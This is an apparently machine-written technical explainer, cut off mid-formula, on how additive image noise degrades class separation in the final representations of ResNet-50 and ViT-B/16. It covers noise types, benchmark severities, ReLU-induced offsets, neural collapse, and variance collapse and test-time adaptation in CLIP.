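# How additive noise degrades image representations in convolutional networks and vision transformers

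## What is additive image noise, and how do the two kinds of network process an image?

Image noise is random variation in pixel values that does not come from the scene. Dim light, warm sensors and faulty transmission produce it, and researchers also add it to test how well image-recognition software tolerates it. That software is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple numerical operations whose settings come from training on labelled pictures. The two dominant designs are convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs). A CNN applies small filters at every position of the image. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and mixes the vectors with one another. Both produce a single vector for the whole image, called the final representation, and a simple last layer uses it to assign a label such as "beagle"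 or "teapot".

People can recognise images with a good deal of noise, but networks are less robust. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on clean and noisy photographs, and a standard mid-sized vision transformer among them fell from 79.2% of labels correct to 62.2%. Accuracy doesn't measure how noise changes the geometry of the vectors behind the labels, so that needs a separate measurement. The vectors of two classes can drift towards each other well before any label changes. Labels can also go wrong while the classes stay well apart, if noise shifts all the vectors together across the last layer's class boundaries.

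### Gaussian noise and clipping

Take an image x with its pixel values scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Additive Gaussian noise turns it into

x′ = x + η, with η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each entry of η is an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A 224 × 224 colour image has three values per pixel, so it receives 150,528 such numbers. At a noise level of σ = 0.1, about two-thirds of the values move by less than a tenth of the full range. Kim and colleagues study this kind of noise because many small independent disturbances add up to something close to a normal distribution, and because sensor readout and heat produce noise of roughly this form in real cameras.

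An image file can't store values below 0 or above 1, so the code that makes noisy test images clips every result to that range. Clipping has little effect on mid-grey pixels, but it changes the average brightness of black and white ones. The noise added to a black pixel is negative half the time, and clipping returns those values to 0. The positive values remain, so the pixel's average rises from 0 to σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ, and its spread shrinks to about 0.58σ. White pixels darken by the same amount. At σ = 0.38, the strongest setting in the ImageNet-C test set described below, the average black pixel becomes 0.15 and the average white pixel 0.85, a loss of 30% of the contrast between them. So although the noise has a mean of zero before clipping, its mean after clipping depends on the image. Leaving the values unclipped would create a different problem. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence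 with deep graph persistence* (2023) points out that software meant to detect altered images could then identify them by their out-of-range pixel values.

### Shot, impulse, speckle and uniform noise

Four other kinds of noise are common in the same experiments. The table describes each one before clipping and gives the typical (root-mean-square) change it makes to a pixel of brightness x.

| Noise | Formula | Relation to the signal | Typical change |
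|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x′ = x + η, η ~ N(0, σ²) | Additive, independent of x | σ |
| Uniform | x′ = x + u, u between −a and a | Additive, independent of x | a/√3 |
| Speckle | x′ = x + xη, η ~ N(0, σ²) | Added in proportion to x | σx |
| Shot (Poisson) | x′ = P/c, P ~ Poisson(cx) | Depends on x | √(x/c) |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | x′ = 0 or 1, each with probability p/2; otherwise x | Replaces x | √(p(x² + (1 − x)²)/2) |

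Uniform noise is drawn from a flat distribution between −a and a. It has the same standard deviation as Gaussian noise of level σ when a = √3·σ, but not every experiment makes this adjustment. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence* multiplied normal and uniform random numbers by the same factors. A uniform number has a standard deviation of only 0.58 if drawn between −1 and 1, or 0.29 if drawn between 0 and 1, so the uniform noise was weaker than the Gaussian noise at every nominal level.

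Shot noise comes from counting photons. A pixel of brightness x collects cx photons on average, and the actual count P varies around that average with variance cx. Dividing P by c restores the right average brightness and leaves a variance of x/c, so a smaller c means less light and more noise. Black pixels stay black, as they do under speckle. Unlike the other types of noise, impulse noise overwrites a fraction p of the values and leaves the rest unchanged. This shifts the average towards grey, from x to (1 − p)x + p/2, much as clipping does under strong Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, name bit errors as one cause of impulse noise.

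Real cameras produce a mixture of these kinds of noise. Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, considered the usual artificial corruptions not realistic enough and built a noise model in which dark pixels are noisier than bright ones, as in camera output. Shot noise grows with brightness, but dark pixels end up noisier, probably in part because cameras store brightness on a tone curve that stretches dark tones along with their noise. Kamann and Rother add their noise to the linear values, before any such curve is applied. Plain Gaussian noise is a convenient approximation, and results obtained with it may not carry over unchanged to a camera at night.

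### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most experiments use one of two public test sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, or copy their settings. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 thumbnails in ten. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities, and released the resulting 75 versions as ImageNet-C. Three of the corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), and the rest are kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion. Speckle noise is one of four extra corruptions provided for tuning a method without using the 15 test corruptions. CIFAR-10-C was made the same way from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In the released files, the first 10,000 images have severity 1 and the last 10,000 have severity 5 (Hendrycks and Dietterich, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P*, 2019).

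The severity number corresponds to a setting in the code that generates the images. The Python library yamle includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code that selects the settings by image size. In that copy, the ImageNet-C rows below apply to images of 65 pixels or more, and the CIFAR-10-C rows apply to images of 32 pixels or fewer.

| Setting | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
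| Gaussian σ, ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Gaussian σ, CIFAR-10-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Shot c, ImageNet-C | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Shot c, CIFAR-10-C | 500 | 250 | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Impulse p, ImageNet-C | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Impulse p, CIFAR-10-C | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The worst Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C (σ = 0.10) is only a little stronger than the mildest in ImageNet-C (σ = 0.08), and at severity 5 the noise variances differ by a factor of 14. The weaker noise does not make CIFAR-10-C the easier test, because a 32 × 32 image has few pixels to average over. Shrinking a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 by averaging 7 × 7 blocks divides the standard deviation of the noise by seven. ImageNet-C's σ of 0.38 becomes about 0.05 (ignoring clipping), which falls between the first two CIFAR-10-C severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich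 reported in an earlier version of their work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones, so a good CIFAR-10-C score is weak evidence of robustness on photographs of ordinary size.

Noise types also differ in strength at the same severity level. For a mid-grey pixel at severity 5 in ImageNet-C, the formulas give a typical change before clipping of 0.38 under Gaussian noise, 0.41 under shot noise and 0.26 under impulse noise. A network that does better on impulse noise at that severity may do so only because the noise is weaker.

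Two details make the released images differ slightly from the formulas. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every noisy image also has a little compression damage. The corruption functions in PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* are written for 224 × 224 images. A network with a larger input size needs an enlarged copy, and enlarging an image after adding the noise spreads the noise across neighbouring pixels, so it is no longer independent from pixel to pixel.

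Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering the representations of image models, omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object, and mislabeling an object that can't be seen is hardly a fault in the network. In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) needed the whole range from a clean image to pure noise. No released set covers that range, so they generated their own at nine severities, the first five of which are Hendrycks and Dietterich's. On CIFAR-10-C, their procedure gave the same results as the released files.

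### Signal-to-noise ratio and spatial frequency

The harm that a given σ does depends on how much variation the picture had to begin with. The signal-to-noise ratio puts the two together:

SNR = Var(x)/σ²,

the variance of the clean pixel values over the variance of the noise, often in decibels as 10·log₁₀(SNR). (Some authors put the mean square of the pixel values on top instead, which gives a larger number for the same image.) For an image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the ratio is 9.8, or about 10 dB, at σ = 0.08. At σ = 0.38 it is 0.43, or −3.6 dB, and the noise has more than twice the power of the picture. A hazy photograph with little contrast starts from a lower variance and reaches that point sooner.

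A single ratio for the whole image does not show which spatial frequencies the noise damages. Fourier analysis splits an image into wave patterns, and the spatial frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it completes across the image. Broad areas of light and shade have low frequencies, while fine texture and sharp edges need high ones. An image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 cycles from side to side, since each cycle takes at least two pixels.

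Independent Gaussian noise has the same expected power, σ², at every frequency. This is because the length-preserving form of the Fourier transform amounts to a rotation of the vector of pixel values, and a rotation does not change the distribution N(0, σ²I). Engineers call such noise white, by analogy with white light. The other kinds in the table are also white after subtracting their average shift, because they too affect each pixel independently.

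In photographs of natural scenes, power falls with frequency f at roughly 1/f², while white noise has equal power at all frequencies, so the noise is stronger than the picture above some crossover frequency. Doubling σ halves that frequency. Suppose a 224 × 224 greyscale image follows 1/f² exactly and has a pixel standard deviation of 0.25, and ignore clipping. At σ = 0.08, the noise exceeds the picture only in the finest detail. The crossover comes at about 54 cycles per image at σ = 0.18 and about 26 at σ = 0.38, where any pattern finer than about nine pixels per cycle is weaker than the noise. Only 4% of the wave components have frequencies under 26 cycles per image, but they hold some 70% of the picture's power. A network that used only coarse structure would therefore lose fairly little information to such noise, while one that depended on fine texture would lose nearly everything.

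### From pixels to label in ResNet-50

The CNN in these comparisons is usually ResNet-50, which has 50 layers of trained weights. Like most image networks, it takes normalised input, which means software first subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides the result by a fixed standard deviation. This scales the picture and the noise in each channel by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

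The first layer, or stem, is a convolution with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels. Each filter output is a weighted sum of 147 values (49 pixels in three colours). The filters move two pixels at a time, which gives a 112 × 112 grid with 64 channels. BatchNorm then rescales each channel using a mean and variance stored from training, and the ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, again moving in steps of two, which reduces the grid to 56 × 56.

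Sixteen residual blocks follow, in four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3. Each block uses three convolutions (1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1), each with its own BatchNorm, to compute a correction F(h) to its input h, and outputs ReLU(h + F(h)). The first block of each stage also adjusts the size of h with a 1 × 1 convolution. Because h is added to F(h), noise in h passes to the next block unless F(h) cancels it. Over the four stages, the grid shrinks from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7 while the number of channels grows from 256 to 2,048.

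Global average pooling then replaces the 49 values in each channel with their mean. The result is ResNet-50's final representation, a vector z of 2,048 non-negative numbers. The linear head computes Wz + b, where W is a trained matrix and b is a trained vector, to get one score for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

### From pixels to label in ViT-B/16

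ViT-B/16 ("B" for base size, 16 for the patch width) cuts the same 224 × 224 image into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, which a single trained matrix turns into a vector of 768 numbers called a token. This patch embedding is the transformer's stem. It is equivalent to a convolution with 16 × 16 filters that move 16 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches share no pixels. The network then adds a trained vector to each token to mark its position, and includes an extra token, called the class token, that doesn't come from any patch.

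The 197 tokens pass through twelve blocks. Each block applies self-attention and then a small two-layer network (an MLP), adding each step's output to its input, as a residual block does. LayerNorm is applied before each step. It rescales each token using the mean and standard deviation of that token's 768 numbers, so these statistics change when noise changes the token, whereas BatchNorm's statistics stay fixed after training.

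Self-attention is where information moves between patches. From every token i the block computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each a vector of 64 numbers. The output for token i is Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, with weights

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√64) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√64).

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so each output is a weighted average over the whole image, with the most weight on tokens whose keys best match the query. Twelve of these "heads" run in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs. Unlike a convolution's weights, which are fixed after training, attention weights depend on the input image, including any noise in it. The MLP then processes each token separately, expanding it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reducing it back to 768.

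After the twelfth block and a last LayerNorm, the class token's 768 numbers form the final representation. A linear head turns them into 1,000 scores, as in ResNet-50. Some vision transformers average the patch tokens instead, including four models in Kim and colleagues' comparison whose names contain "gap" (global average pooling).

The vectors that reach the two heads differ in scale as well as length. ResNet-50's 2,048 averages have no fixed scale, and noise can make them grow or shrink together. In ViT-B/16, LayerNorm brings the 768 numbers to a standard spread just before they reach the head. A distance of 5 between two images therefore doesn't mean the same thing in both networks. Comparing the networks requires a quantity without units, such as the distance between classes relative to the scatter within them.

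## How does zero-mean noise bring the classes together in the final representation?

A measure of class separation that doesn't depend on units starts by splitting the spread of the final representations into two parts. Write zᵢ for the final representation of image i, m_c for the mean vector of class c, and m for the mean of all the vectors. For C classes with equal numbers of images,

between-class variance: B = (1/C) Σ_c ‖m_c − m‖²

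within-class variance: W = the average over all images of ‖zᵢ − m_c‖², where c is the class of image i

separation ratio: R = B/W.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. B and W add up to the total variance, the average squared distance of an image's vector from m. Doubling every vector quadruples B and W but leaves R unchanged, so we can compare R between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

Suppose a final representation has four numbers. The first two depend on the class and the last two on the background. Two photographs of beagles give (5, 1, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 1, 3), and two of teapots give (1, 5, 3, 1) and (1, 5, 1, 3). The class means are (5, 1, 2, 2) and (1, 5, 2, 2), and the overall mean is (3, 3, 2, 2). The squared distance from each class mean to the overall mean is 2² + 2² = 8, so B = 8. The squared distance from each photograph to its class mean is 1² + 1² = 2, so W = 2 and R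 = 8/2 = 4.

R resembles a criterion that the statistician R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936 for telling groups apart. Both divide between-class variance by within-class variance, but Fisher's does so only along the single direction that makes the ratio largest. In the example, that direction is the first number minus the second. Every beagle scores 4 on it and every teapot −4, with no scatter, so Fisher's criterion is infinite while R is 4. Because R includes scatter in directions that a classifier may ignore, it can fall substantially without the classifier mislabeling any images.

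### Neural collapse

Training on clean images raises the separation ratio. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of CNN on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks labelled almost every training image correctly. During this phase, the vectors of each class contracted towards their mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(C − 1) between any two, which is the widest separation that all pairs of C vectors can have at once. The last layer also came to assign each image to the class with the nearest mean. They call this pattern neural collapse.

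They tracked it with Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where Tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, † marks a pseudoinverse, and Σ_W and Σ_B are covariance matrices with traces W and B. This quantity goes to zero as the clusters tighten. It counts scatter only along directions in which the class means differ, so it is closer to Fisher's criterion than R is, and in the four-number example it is already zero. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), also describes another measure, the share of images that the nearest-mean rule misclassifies.

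Smaller scatter relative to the distance between classes should make classification easier, as *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) argues, but it is only loosely linked to accuracy on new images. Papyan and colleagues measured ImageNet test accuracy when the training error first reached zero and again at the end of training. Accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for their ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for their DenseNet, although the training clusters kept tightening. Real networks also don't collapse completely. In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) attribute this partly to the last layers' limited ability to rework intermediate features that are still far from collapsed.

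Papyan and colleagues expected the collapsed arrangement to be stable against both random noise and adversarial changes, which are small changes computed to cause an error. They tested robustness only to adversarial changes.

### A linear network keeps its class means

In a network with no nonlinear steps, the final representation is z = Ax for some matrix A. Noise changes it to A(x + η) = Ax + Aη. The entries of Aη are weighted sums of zero-mean numbers, so they also average to zero. The class means therefore don't move, and B doesn't change. The scatter grows from W to W + σ²S, where S is the sum of the squared entries of A, so the separation ratio falls to B/(W + σ²S).

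A small enough change to the input has a nearly linear effect on a network's output, even though the network itself isn't linear. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024) applied this to ImageBind, a model that labels an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of the class names. Let f(x) be the clean image's vector and J the matrix of rates at which its entries change with each pixel value. The vectors of noisy copies are then centred on f(x), with covariance σ²JJᵀ. In a choice between class names with vectors t₀ and t₁, the score difference f(x)·(t₀ − t₁) keeps its clean value on average but now has a standard deviation of σ‖Jᵀ(t₀ − t₁)‖. Under this approximation, noise causes errors only through this spread, and an image labelled correctly when clean would keep its label more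 than half the time, however strong the noise.

Salman and colleagues then took one photograph from each of ten classes and added 100 random noise patterns to each. ImageBind, whose image encoder is a ViT with 630 million weights, labelled every copy correctly at standard deviations up to 0.3 and made errors above that. This fits the linear prediction, but we can't tell from the labels whether the average vector stayed in place. A standard deviation of 0.3 is also large for a linear approximation.

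### ReLU turns zero-mean noise into an offset

ReLU has the same effect on a unit inside the network as clipping has on a black pixel. It removes the negative half of the noise, so the average becomes positive. Take a unit whose input is exactly 0 on a clean image and τZ on noisy copies, where Z is a standard normal random number. The symbol τ stands for the noise level at that unit, to keep it apart from the pixel noise level σ. The unit's average output is

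E[ReLU(τZ)] = τ ∫₀^∞ z·exp(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = τ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4τ.

The output's variance is ½(1 − 1/π)τ², or about 0.34τ². Rectification therefore removes half of the noise power τ² that enters the unit, passes on 34% as random variation and turns the remaining 16% into a constant offset.

Most units have clean inputs that aren't exactly zero. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021) derives the mean and variance of ReLU outputs for clusters centred anywhere. For a clean input a and Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, the mean output is τφ(a/τ) + aΦ(a/τ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. At a = 3τ, the noise passes through almost unchanged and adds almost no offset, and at a = −3τ, the output stays close to zero. The offset therefore comes mainly from units whose clean inputs are close to zero.

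Rectification can also change the gap between class means. For example, if a unit's clean inputs are 2 for beagles and 0 for teapots, its clean outputs are also 2 and 0. At τ = 2, its average outputs are 2.17 and 0.80, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.37. But if the clean inputs are −1 and −3, the clean outputs are both 0, and the same noise creates a small gap of 0.34.

An offset in one layer shifts the inputs of the next. If N units, each with an offset of 0.4τ, feed a unit through weights that average w̄, that unit's input shifts by 0.4τNw̄ on every image. *Linearly Constrained Weights* (2024) describes the same effect geometrically, with the shift depending on the angle between a unit's weights and the average activation vector. Trained biases don't reliably cancel the shift, because training sets them to reduce the loss rather than specifically to cancel it. Training on clean images also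 can't set biases to correct for an offset that only noise produces.

Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, fed pure Gaussian noise into a 600-layer residual network with random weights and no normalisation layers. The squared mean of each channel grew with depth until it exceeded the channel's variance, which means that unrelated noise images produced strongly correlated activations. Removing the ReLUs kept the means near zero, as did forcing the weights into each unit to average zero. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) informally explains the growth with depth. Multiplying by a random matrix preserves the ratio of mean to spread on average, and every ReLU then raises the mean and lowers the variance. Both results concern untrained networks, so they establish the mechanism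 but not how large the effect is in a trained one. BatchNorm can subtract a shift in the mean only if its stored statistics match the noisy data, which a later section examines.

The MLPs in a ViT normally use GELU, a smoothed ReLU defined as x·Φ(x). Its average output for an input of τZ is τ²/√(2π(1 + τ²)). This average is 0.28 at τ = 1 and approaches 0.4τ as the noise gets stronger. At τ = 0.1, it is a tenth of ReLU's average.

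### Normalisation shrinks the class signal

An offset that is the same for every image shifts all the vectors equally, so it changes neither B nor W. It matters once the network rescales each vector to a fixed length, because the offset and the random noise then take up part of that length and leave less for the class signal.

The four clean vectors in the beagle and teapot example all have length 6, so their squared length is 36. Suppose the representation has 400 more units whose input is 0 on every clean image, and noise with τ = 0.5 reaches all 404 units. The table shows B and W after normalisation, which divides them by the average squared length.

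| | B | W | R | Average squared length | B, normalised | W, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 0.22 | 0.056 |
| Noise, no ReLU | 8 | 103 | 0.08 | 137 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| Noise, ReLU | 8 | 37 | 0.22 | 87 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Noise, ReLU, average over 49 positions | 8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 53 | 0.15 | 0.051 |

ReLU improves the separation ratio here compared with the linear case, because it discards half the noise power in the 400 silent units. It also gives each of those units an offset of 0.2, which adds 400 × 0.2² = 16 to the squared length. The last row adds the averaging that ResNet-50 does over its 49 grid positions, on the assumption that the noise is independent at each position. Averaging divides the random variance by 49 and leaves the offset untouched, so nearly all the extra length is now offset. Only in this row are both normalised variances below their clean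 values. (Neighbouring positions in a real ResNet draw on many of the same pixels, so averaging would remove less.)

Despite this noise, a classifier that used the first number minus the second would label practically every image in the example correctly at R = 0.08. This is because each class's mean for this difference is more than five standard deviations of noise from the midpoint between the classes, even without averaging.

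Sparser representations should degrade less, since they have fewer weak activations for noise to inflate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, found results consistent with this in a CNN. They compared ordinary ResNet-18 features with two sparser kinds, one trained to be non-negative and one from a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the largest activations. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, both sparser kinds gave higher accuracy under Gaussian noise, and the advantage grew with the noise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better separation between features, but removing weak, noise-driven activations would have a similar effect on accuracy, so the accuracy results alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

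### Variance collapse in CLIP

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) reports the most direct measurements of B and W on noisy images. It studies CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP scales all the vectors to length 1. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with the vectors of descriptions such as "a photo of a teapot" and picks the description whose vector gives the largest dot product.

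Bao and colleagues computed B, W and their sum from the true labels in 76 settings per test set, covering the clean images and 15 standard corruptions at five severities each. Both B and W fell steadily as severity increased for every corruption, including Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. They call this variance collapse, in which all images drift closer together, whatever their class. It differs from the similarly named neural collapse, in which W shrinks while the class means stay far apart.

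B followed accuracy most closely. The table gives the correlation of each variance with accuracy across the 76 settings.

| Image encoder | Test set | Between-class (B) | Within-class (W) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100-C | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

These high correlations are weak evidence that the loss of between-class variance causes the errors. The settings differ mainly in how badly the images are damaged, and any quantity that falls steadily with damage will correlate with accuracy. For example, lower W means tighter classes, which ought to help, yet accuracy was lower where W was lower. Also, only 15 of the 76 settings use noise, and the coefficients pool them with blur, weather and digital corruptions.

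Because CLIP's vectors have length 1 and the test sets have equal numbers of images per class, the quantities obey an exact identity:

‖m‖² + B + W = 1.

If B and W both fall, the overall mean m must get longer, which means the images share a larger component. This follows from the measurements without any model of the network, but the identity does not determine the cause. Noise may add a new component to every vector, as a ReLU offset does, or it may weaken the features that distinguish images, so that a component already present in clean images takes up more of the fixed length.

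### The variance-collapse theorem

Bao and colleagues' explanation assumes that noise and other corruptions add something new. Their Theorem 3.1 describes two equally common classes and gives each image a hidden vector with four blocks:

- a class signal, +μ for one class and −μ for the other
- d_irr numbers unrelated to the class, such as background, each +1 or −1 at random
- a shift sδ, identical for every image, where s is the severity of the corruption
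- d_noise numbers of random noise, each +s or −s.

Adding up the squares gives every image the same squared length,

N(s) = ‖μ‖² + d_irr + s²‖δ‖² + s²d_noise.

The model then scales each vector to length 1, which divides all squared distances by N(s). The two class means differ from the overall mean only by ±μ, and images differ from their class mean only in the two random blocks. With enough images, therefore,

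B = ‖μ‖²/N(s) and W = (d_irr + s²d_noise)/N(s).

The table shows this calculation for ‖μ‖² = 10, d_irr = 30, ‖δ‖² = 40 and d_noise = 20. The last column gives the results with the shared shift removed.

| | s = 0 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 1 with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(s) | 40 | 55 | 100 | 60 |
| Between-class variance (B) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Within-class variance (W) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
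| Separation ratio (R) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B always falls as s increases, but W falls only if ‖δ‖² is greater than (d_noise/d_irr)·‖μ‖², which is 6.7 for these numbers. Without a shared shift, W rises from 0.75 to 0.83 because random noise scatters the images of each class. In this model, then, the drop in W that Bao and colleagues measured under pixel noise requires a systematic shift. They give weather and digital transformations as examples of what produces δ and put random noise in a separate block. But Gaussian pixel noise has no systematic part before clipping, so their finding suggests that the network itself turns random noise into a systematic shift. Rectification does this, and for units at zero the shift is proportional to the noise level, which matches the form sδ in the theorem.

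Clipping is another possible source of the shift. It can't explain much in CIFAR-10-C, where the noise is too weak to push most mid-tones out of range, but it could contribute a good deal at the highest severities of ImageNet-C. Other evidence supports shared shifts. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Ramos and colleagues found that visual features systematically encode how an image was captured and processed, and that these traces can influence predictions more than the image's content does.

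The shared shift does not change the separation ratio, which is ‖μ‖²/(d_irr + s²d_noise) with or without δ. It brings the classes closer together in absolute terms and shrinks the scatter within them by the same factor. The random block alone lowers R from 0.33 to 0.20.

### How well do the theorem's assumptions hold?

The theorem doesn't cover classification errors. Dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change which text description gives the largest dot product. If the text vectors for the two classes differ only along μ, every image keeps its correct label at every severity, even as B falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Errors could arise if the difference between the text vectors also overlapped with δ, which would push all images towards one class, or with the random blocks. Bao and colleagues suggest that variance collapse could be a key factor in the loss of accuracy, but in their model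 the shift and the noise cause the collapse, and either could also cause errors directly.

The model also keeps the class signal at full strength however severe the corruption. In a network that relies on fine texture, real noise would weaken μ and the background features. Both variances could then fall with a much smaller δ than the theorem requires. They could even fall with no δ if the clean vectors already had a common component, but the theorem excludes this case because its clean vectors average to zero.

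The model also assumes that the shift is identical for every image. In practice, the offset from ReLU depends on which units are near zero, and these differ between a beagle and a teapot. A shift that differs between classes changes B directly and can raise or lower it. The model also omits the mean subtraction in LayerNorm, which would cancel an offset that was equal in all entries. However, a layer with unequal weights makes the offset uneven, so most of it could survive. Finally, using a single W per class treats each class as one cluster, so it can't show whether noise has split a ViT's class into several.

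Bao and colleagues measured three encoders, all vision transformers, each on a different test set. Their correlations therefore can't show whether encoder size or patch size matters, or how a CNN would compare, although CLIP also exists with ResNet encoders. The averaging example above, in which ReLU and pooling produce variance collapse, fits a CNN more closely than the vision transformers in which Bao and colleagues observed the collapse.

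### What adaptation recovers

Bao and colleagues also tried to reverse the collapse by adjusting CLIP while it processes noisy images. Because the test images have no labels, the method uses CLIP's predictions as provisional labels. It calculates B from these and takes one gradient step on the LayerNorm weights to increase it. After each batch, the method resets the encoder to its original weights but keeps running averages of the class means and gradients. It also mixes each class's text vector with the average vector of the images CLIP has assigned to that class so far.

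In the theorem's model, such a step always reduces the weight on the shared shift. It also increases the weight on the class signal if the provisional labels depend more on that signal than on background or noise. The table shows percentage accuracy at severity 5 before and after adaptation.

| Encoder and test set | Clean, unadapted | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Average of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
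| ViT-B/32, CIFAR-10-C | 88.3 | 35.5 → 59.0 | 40.0 → 62.4 | 43.2 → 54.2 | 59.0 → 71.0 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100-C | 68.4 | 19.7 → 29.4 | 21.4 → 30.8 | 25.3 → 38.6 | 35.8 → 44.1 |
| ViT-L/14, ImageNet-C | 73.0 | 27.4 → 33.0 | 29.4 → 34.3 | 28.7 → 37.3 | 39.6 → 47.0 |

Under Gaussian noise, adaptation recovers 45% of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 20% on CIFAR-100-C and 12% on ImageNet-C. Some of that probably comes from averaging several phrasings of each class description, since averaging them without adaptation gives accuracies of 38.8%, 22.9% and 29.1% on the same images. Adaptation also raises accuracy on clean images by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points, so not all of the gain comes from repairing noise damage.

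On CIFAR-100-C, B computed from the true labels rose along with accuracy. This is better evidence than the correlations because Bao and colleagues changed the network and kept the images the same. It still doesn't show that the rise in B caused the rise in accuracy, because reducing a shared shift would both increase B and correct biased labels, and the method also changes the text vectors.

The gain from adaptation depends on the batch size. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy after adaptation is 23.9% with one image per batch, barely above the ensemble, and 31.4% with 50. On CIFAR-10-C, it reaches 57.9% even with single images. Adjusting all the LayerNorms also works much better than adjusting only the last block, with an average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C of 71.0% compared with 63.4%, so the damage is probably not confined to the final normalisation step, where the theorem places it.

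All these adaptation results are for severity 5, which *SwordBench* leaves out. There, CLIP's accuracy starts to drop visibly at severity 3 under Gaussian noise and at severity 4 under shot noise. It is an open question how much adaptation would help at these more moderate levels.

Mixing the corruptions is a rough test of the shared-shift explanation. Different corruptions should produce different shifts, so a mixed stream of images has no single δ to reduce. When Bao and colleagues mixed all 15 corruption types, the average gain fell from 12.0 to 6.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, from 8.3 to 4.0 on CIFAR-100-C and from 7.4 to 5.6 on ImageNet-C. The remaining gains may come from features common to many corruptions, or from improvements that also help on clean images.

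## How do the representations of CNNs and vision transformers differ under each type of noise?

Bao and colleagues measured variance collapse only in vision transformers. Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, added five kinds of noise to CIFAR-10 images and compared the accuracy of a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a CNN (ResNet-50). The ViT kept much more of its accuracy under every kind of noise. They also clustered each network's internal vectors to see how well the clusters matched the classes. These results are harder to interpret, because the rule for choosing the clusters can hide the mixing of classes.

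### Clusters, purity and homogeneity

The method takes 200 test images, 20 from each class, and records one vector per image at a chosen layer. It compares vectors a and b by their cosine distance, 1 − a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which depends only on the angle between them. The method links every pair of images closer than a threshold ε, and images connected directly or through a chain of links form a cluster. At ε = 0, every image is its own cluster. As ε grows, clusters merge until only one is left. This is the simplest case of persistent homology, a mathematical technique that tracks the shape of a set of points across scales. As Athreya and Rosen point out, it gives essentially the same merges as single-linkage clustering, an older statistical method.

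Two scores compare the clusters with the true classes. For N images,

purity = (1/N) × the sum, over clusters, of the number of images from the cluster's commonest class

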